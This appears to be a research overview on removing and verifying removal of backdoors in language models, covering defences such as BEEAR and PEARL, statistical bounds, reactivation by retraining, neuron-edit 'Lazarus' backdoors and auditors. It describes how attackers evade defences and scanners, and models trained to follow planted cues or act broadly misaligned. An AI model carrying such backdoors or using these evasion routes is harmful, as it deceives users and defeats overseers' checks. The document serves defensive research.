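Attackers have already adapted to BEEAR. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, EmbedX limits how its trigger changes the model's activity, partly to make it harder to notice. With these limits, BEEAR reduced the ASR only from 100% to 82%, whereas the ASR after BEEAR was 44.5% without them. The figures come from EmbedX's designers, but they show that a defence based on a typical internal shift can lose much of its effect when the attacker avoids that shift.

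An attacker could evade the defence more simply by choosing a payload the defender doesn't expect. If a defender plants a dummy backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, there is no reason to expect that removing it will also remove a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads and removing them together, but they haven't tried it. They expect this to require more resources and possibly make the model less useful. No set of dummies could include everything a language model might do.

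## How can anyone show that a backdoor is gone?

Nobody can show by testing alone that a language model has no backdoor left, because nobody can try every possible trigger. A defender can support narrower claims, and people who report that they have removed a backdoor may mean any of these:

- The payload no longer appears when a prompt contains the trigger that the defender tested.
- The payload doesn't appear for related triggers either, such as a misspelling or a paraphrase.
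- The payload doesn't return when someone trains the model further.

Each claim needs its own experiment. Most of the removal results described so far concern only the tested trigger.

### What zero payloads in n tests supports

Suppose a repaired model still produces the payload on a share p of triggered prompts. If a defender tests n independent prompts, the chance of seeing no payload at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

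(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would find zero cases less than one time in 20.

| Triggered prompts tested, with no payload | 95% upper bound on the ASR |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Each of NEEDLE's zero scores on code injection came from 200 triggered prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 triggered prompts would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰) of getting the payload at least once.

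The bound holds only for the trigger that the defender tested and for prompts like those in the test. The code-injection backdoor activates only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a request for code. A million triggered questions about cooking would therefore give a score of zero and a very small bound, even if the defender had repaired nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the scorer detects every payload. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(sn), so missing half the payloads doubles the bound. If the scorer detects none, a score of zero is no evidence that the backdoor is gone.

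### A payload that changed its wording

An independent researcher re-tested two removal methods from the paper *Backdoor Attribution* and found that a scorer missed many payloads. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". One method switches off the attention heads that contribute most to this payload. The other computes a "backdoor vector" from those heads' activity and subtracts it from the activity of one layer.

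The paper's attack success rate (ASR) counted only answers that contained the exact sentence. Switching off 32 heads in the Llama model reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to about 65% on new prompts. But 58 of the 256 answers contained a variation on "We are sorry" instead, and about 99% of all answers were still refusals.

Subtracting the vector seemed to work much better, with an ASR below 5% on the Llama model at the best layer. At that layer, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Exact-match scoring counted all of these refusals as successful repairs.

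The researcher then used a language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and calculated a behavioural attack success rate:

1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share expected without the backdoor's effect)

For the Llama model, this was 1 − 30.5/65.6, or about 54%, so subtracting the vector restored only 46% of the lost good answers. Judged by exact match, it appeared 95% successful. On the Qwen model, the two figures were 28% and 75%.

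The exact-match score also led to a worse choice of repair. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of the Llama model scored best, although subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

The behavioural measure doesn't separate a surviving backdoor from damage caused by the repair, because a wrong answer counts against the repair in either case. It also relies on the judging model, which agreed with the researcher on 256 of 280 answers checked by hand. But the definition of removal requires triggered prompts to get the model's ordinary answers, so a model that mostly apologises, for whatever reason, doesn't meet it.

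### Triggers that nobody tested

A backdoor can respond to inputs that the attacker never chose, as the trigger scanner's results showed. Microsoft, which built the scanner, lists activation by partial or approximate "fuzzy" triggers as one of three signs of a poisoned model, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). The researcher who re-tested *Backdoor Attribution* also noticed that text related in meaning to the year trigger could activate the backdoor.

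A defender should therefore test variants as well as the exact trigger. For "Current Year: 2024", these might include the year alone, a full date, the same statement in another language, and the phrase at the end of the prompt instead of the beginning. If the defender tests k variants on n prompts each and never sees the payload, a 95% bound that covers all of them at once is approximately:

(3 + ln k)/n

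With 20 variants and 200 prompts for each, the bound is 3.0%, compared with 1.5% for a single trigger. This loss of certainty is small, so there is little statistical reason to test only one string.

But the larger test still doesn't measure how the model responds to a variant that the defender left out. A statistical bound applies to a population that the tester can sample from, and nobody knows how to sample from all the triggers an attacker might have used. An input detector such as BEAT might block some untested triggers once the model is in use, but that wouldn't show that the backdoor is gone.

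### Image classifiers that relearned their backdoors

The main early evidence about reactivation comes from image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models that classified images from three standard datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They left language models to future work.

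They repaired the classifiers with five published methods, all of which reduced the attack success rate to a low level. Then they retrained each repaired model for five passes on 1,000 pictures. Only a few of these pictures combined the trigger with the attacker's label, less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor.

Retraining quickly brought the backdoors back. Models repaired with a pruning method and a fine-tuning method, both among the best at the time, regained average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%, respectively. A clean classifier given the same retraining did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept something that the clean one never had.

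The one repair that lasted was the image equivalent of OSFT, in which Min and colleagues trained on pictures containing the real trigger, with their correct labels. The average ASR on one classifier was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after retraining. A method that had to reconstruct the trigger was less durable, which suggests that a substitute trigger can suppress a backdoor without removing all of it.

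To find out why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models:

W(t) = (1 − t) W_backdoored + t W_repaired

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired model, and at t = 0 it is the backdoored one. Mixtures based on the ordinary repairs regained an attack success rate (ASR) of more than 20% when t was below 0.5. With the repair that used the real trigger, ASR stayed at 2% or less until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs stop too close to the backdoored weights, so a little retraining can move the model back toward them.

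Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization, addresses this by calculating each training update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, so it keeps correcting the backdoor after the repaired model has stopped showing it. On the same classifier, the ASR was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after retraining.

They also reactivated backdoors without changing the weights. They trained a small program to make slight changes to triggered pictures, which raised the repaired models' ASR by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean models. To train the program, they needed a retrained copy of the repaired model. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, also from 2024, similarly reports that backdoors can lie dormant in defended models and reactivate at inference. In such cases, the repair fails on related triggers and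 the backdoor can return because much of the mechanism is still in place.

### Suppressing a known cue in a language model

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether repairs to language models survive further training. They used two faulty models. The first, mentioned earlier, follows misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. The second was trained on insecure code and shows emergent misalignment without an identifiable cue.

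The cheating model was trained on 2,000 questions, 1,600 of which contained a cue. There were four kinds of cue: fake grading code, metadata, a claim by an expert, and a system note. In the sample answers, the reasoning mentioned the cue partway through and then followed it.

This training raised GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate, the share of its correct answers that it abandoned for the planted one, from 26.1% to 70.3%. Undoing the training exactly would only return the rate to 26.1%, so the cue would still have considerable influence. To remove that influence too, a repair has to make the model less responsive to the cue than it was before the training.

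The defender knows the cue in this case, so He and colleagues could train directly against it. They used 1,000 other questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer. The table compares several ways of using these questions. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Prefix-SFT cuts off a cheating answer partway, adds a sentence that changes course, and trains the model to continue from there with the correct answer. All figures are percentages.

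| Model state or repair | GPT-OSS-20B, cheating | GPT-OSS-20B, correct with cue | Qwen3-4B, cheating | Qwen3-4B, correct with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 26.1 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 42.9 |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| SFT | 5.9 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 48.5 | 4.7 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 1.3 |
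| GRPO after a short SFT stage | 7.2 | 48.6 | 1.3 | 41.6 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 55.4 | 1.6 | 48.1 |

Gradient ascent gave the Qwen model the lowest cheating rate in the table, but the repaired model answered only 0.7% of questions correctly when the cue was present, compared with 39.5% without it. The repair replaced cheating with near-total failure on the prompts it was supposed to fix, which would not be apparent from the cheating rate alone.

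The good repairs differ by only a few questions. After each of them, GPT-OSS-20B answered about 115 of the 200 test questions correctly without the cue, so a rate of 5.9% is about seven questions and 2.0% is about two. The researchers repeated each repair three times, and the results varied by less than one point for both SFT and PEARL, so PEARL's lead is probably real. The test used the same four kinds of cue as the training, so the results don't show whether another kind would still trigger the backdoor.

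### How PEARL trains on partly misaligned answers

When a model's sampled answers are all good, ordinary reinforcement learning barely changes it and gives it no practice at recovering from the start of a bad answer. But later training may make the model start bad answers again.

Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), the method that He and colleagues propose, creates those positions on purpose:

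1. Collect bad answers. The faulty model answers each training prompt 50 times, and the researchers keep the answers that cheat.
2. Optionally, run a short stage of SFT on good answers.
3. Choose starting points. For each prompt, one starting point is the prompt alone. The two others add the beginning of a saved bad answer, cut at a random point up to 256 tokens in.
4. Sample four continuations from each starting point. A continuation that reaches the correct answer scores +1, and one that reaches the planted answer scores −1. Training ignores other wrong answers.
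5. Update the weights to favour the continuations that did better than others from the same starting point.

The strength of each update depends on the advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is the continuation's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose one of four continuations recovers and scores +1, while the other three cheat and score −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantage is +1.73 for the recovery and −0.58 for each cheating continuation. Comparing continuations only within their own group keeps the easy prompts from outweighing the difficult starts.

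PEARL starts from answers that are already partly bad and trains the model only on the tokens it writes itself, so the model learns to abandon a bad answer without learning to write the bad beginning. Path-Aware Minimization uses similar logic, but starts from weights partway back to the faulty model.

### What happened after further training

He and colleagues then trained the repaired models on cheating examples again. The table gives the cheating rate of GPT-OSS-20B.

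| Repair | Before | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

PEARL lasted best, but after retraining on 2,000 examples, its cheating rate was close to the untouched model's 26.1%. Prefix-SFT also used the beginnings of bad answers in training but lasted no better than plain SFT, so PEARL's benefit seems to come from practising recovery through reinforcement learning and not merely from exposure to those beginnings. When the researchers raised the retraining learning rate fivefold, every repair weakened substantially at 2,000 examples.

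On Qwen3-4B, plain SFT lasted better than PEARL. Both repaired versions cheated on about 7.5% of questions after 500 examples, but after 2,000 the SFT version had a much lower rate. He and colleagues suggest that SFT did well because its training data targeted the cue directly. That can't be the full explanation, since SFT had the same kind of data on GPT-OSS-20B and did worse than PEARL there. Two models are too few to tell whether size, model family or something else made the difference.

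Most users who fine-tune a model don't use cheating examples, so the researchers also trained the repaired models on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the cues. On GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model repaired with SFT, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the one repaired with PEARL. These examples didn't teach cheating, so the rise suggests that some of the suppression wore off. The models could be returning to the untouched model's tendency to follow cues rather than to the planted behaviour. The effect was smaller on Qwen3-4B, with final rates of 4.5% for SFT and 4.0% for PEARL.

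### When there is no cue to train against

When a model misbehaves broadly, the defender has no trigger to insert into training prompts. He et al. produced such a model by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. If a user says they are bored, for example, such a model might suggest taking expired medicine.

The researchers repaired it with 500 general safety questions and good answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. SFT on these examples reduced the misalignment rate to 3.8%, and a short SFT stage followed by PEARL reduced it to 1.0%. For this task, PEARL used a language model's alignment score as the reward.

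The next table shows the results of training the repaired models on insecure code again. The first row is the control, an untouched model given the same training.

| Starting model | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Repaired with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Repaired with Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
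| Repaired with GRPO after SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Repaired with PEARL after SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

A low misalignment rate immediately after the repair is a poor predictor of how long the repair will last. Prefix-SFT started with half as much misalignment as GRPO but ended with twice as much. On a separate set of 48 questions, Prefix-SFT started slightly better than PEARL, at 1.2% against 1.6%, but after 18,000 examples its rate was 12.5% and PEARL's was 2.0%.

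PEARL's result could have been an artefact, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and judged the final answers. When three other models judged the answers, PEARL's misalignment rate was at most 1.4% at every stage. With the same three judges, the rate after SFT, before any retraining, ranged from 3.8% to 12.1%, so SFT's exact misalignment rate is much less certain than its ranking below PEARL.

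PEARL also samples up to three times as many answers per prompt as ordinary GRPO. When both sampled the same number, in a version without the SFT stage, GRPO reached 1.5% after 18,000 examples and PEARL reached 0.1%. GRPO had reached 3.2% with a third as many samples, so extra sampling helps but doesn't explain all of PEARL's advantage.

PEARL requires a model that already shows its fault, because the defender has to collect bad answers before training. If the model had a hidden backdoor with an unknown trigger, the defender would have no bad answers to collect.

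### Returning behaviour and newly learned behaviour

The untouched control model had never been misaligned, yet it picked up the behaviour from insecure code faster than any of the repaired models in the table. The rise from 3.8% to 14.8% after SFT is not evidence that the repair left the old fault intact, because training on the same bad data would have produced at least as much misalignment in a model with no history of it.

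In the image experiments, the control had the opposite result. Retraining restored the backdoor in repaired classifiers but did not create one in clean classifiers, which suggests that the repair had left part of the backdoor behind. A reactivation test can support a claim about removal only if it includes a comparable model that never had the backdoor. If the repaired model relearns the payload faster than the comparison model learns it, the repair was incomplete.

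He and colleagues don't report such a control for retraining on cheating examples. They had raised the untouched model's rate from 26.1% to 70.3% with three passes through 2,000 examples, but they didn't match the amount of training, so the comparison can't show how much of the later 35.5% was left over from before.

The control matters less to someone who only wants a model that stays safe. If a customer's data makes the model misbehave, it makes little difference to users whether an old fault returned or a new one appeared. For that purpose, the right measure is the absolute rate after further training, which tests resistance to harmful fine-tuning as much as backdoor removal.

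### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

A defender who has a model's weights can also inspect them for signs of tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reports that someone could plant a backdoor in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The researchers call the technique Lazarus because it uses neurons that are normally almost inactive. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

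The technical paper *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested edits to three open models with 8 to 31 billion weights. The edited version of the smallest model predicted the complete payload in 98.6% to 100% of cases with the trigger, and the payload never appeared in cases without it. An edited 27-billion-weight model completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference too small to raise suspicion. But the attack rates come from predictions on recorded text, so they don't show how often a freely acting agent would carry out the command.

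The researchers then gave two AI auditors 114 edited and 103 unedited models, one at a time, without the original weights or any hint about the attack. Each auditor had up to two hours per model.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
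| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A report of tampering from either auditor was strong evidence that a model had been edited, but neither auditor could give good evidence that a model was clean. Astra never declared a model clean, and Opus 5.5 declared 47 of the 114 edited models clean. If the odds that a model had been edited were 1 to 10 before the audit, a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower them only to about 1 to 23.

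A simple statistical detector, built from five measurements of the last layer's neurons, caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. That false alarm rate would be a problem for a site that hosts many models. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, screening 10,000 would catch about nine of the ten edited models and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones.

The detector may do worse against other attacks, because its training and test models came from the same family of edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam criticised Microsoft's announcement for giving no detection rates. The technical paper does give them, but he also objected, correctly, that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an edit an attacker had designed to avoid it.

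### Comparing a model with its original weights

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. This is his judgement rather than a measured result, because the published detection rates are for audits without the original weights. Comparison should help because a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning spreads small changes across many.

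For each neuron i, a defender can calculate how far its weights have moved:

dᵢ = ‖wᵢ(new) − wᵢ(original)‖

Suppose fine-tuning moves each of 10,000 neurons by about 0.01, and an edit moves seven of them by 2. Comparing the old and new weights makes those seven easy to find, because they moved 200 times as far as the rest. An auditor with only the new weights sees seven unusual neurons but has to guess whether they were always unusual.

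Comparing a model's weights with the original's works only if the original is trustworthy. A backdoor that entered through poisoned pretraining data is already in the original, so subtracting one set of weights from the other would not reveal it. The comparison may also miss a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because its changes could be spread as widely as those of any legitimate fine-tuning. Most of the backdoors in the experiments described earlier were planted by fine-tuning.

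*Lazare, veni foras* also recommends cryptographic signatures that record where a model came from and how its developers changed it. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model was safe when it was signed.

A defender who has a trusted original can also go back to it, though this loses the same skills as deleting a backdoored adapter would. Reverting gives the strongest available evidence of removal, because it doesn't depend on knowing the trigger or on any test results.

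### Undetectable backdoors in theory

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs rest on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption and cover two settings.

A tester who can send inputs to a classifier but can't see its weights can't guarantee that it has no backdoor. An attacker can add to any classifier a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input, and only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ.

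In the other setting, the tester sees all the weights and the training data. The result here is much narrower, covering particular simple models, such as those that use random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws one layer of weights at random and trains only the layer above it. The attacker plants the backdoor by drawing those random weights from a subtly different distribution. The proof doesn't extend to language models, whose developers train all the layers. It also doesn't conflict with the Lazarus detection results, because it shows only that some backdoors in certain models leave no detectable mark in the weights.

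A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to remove its effect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved this for some problems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The simplest case is a model that is supposed to compute a linear function f, for which the following is true for any r:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose the correct rule is f(x) = 3x, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 when x is 7. Instead of asking for the answer at 7, the defender picks a random number, say 5, and asks for the answers at 7 + 5 = 12 and at 5. The model gives 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, so the defender gets the correct answer for 7 without ever finding out whether 7 was a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, and both questions look like ordinary random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the procedure with other random numbers makes an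 error even less likely.

The theorems show that a defender can recover the correct answer for each input of interest when the correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function. The defender can also remove every backdoor from the model at once if the correct answers lie close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, one that a few simple wave patterns largely account for. Both methods use the model's answers and not its weights, but they require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure. Nobody has found such a structure for open-ended text, so a defender who suspects a prompt about brewing can't recover the right answer by subtracting the answer to a second prompt.
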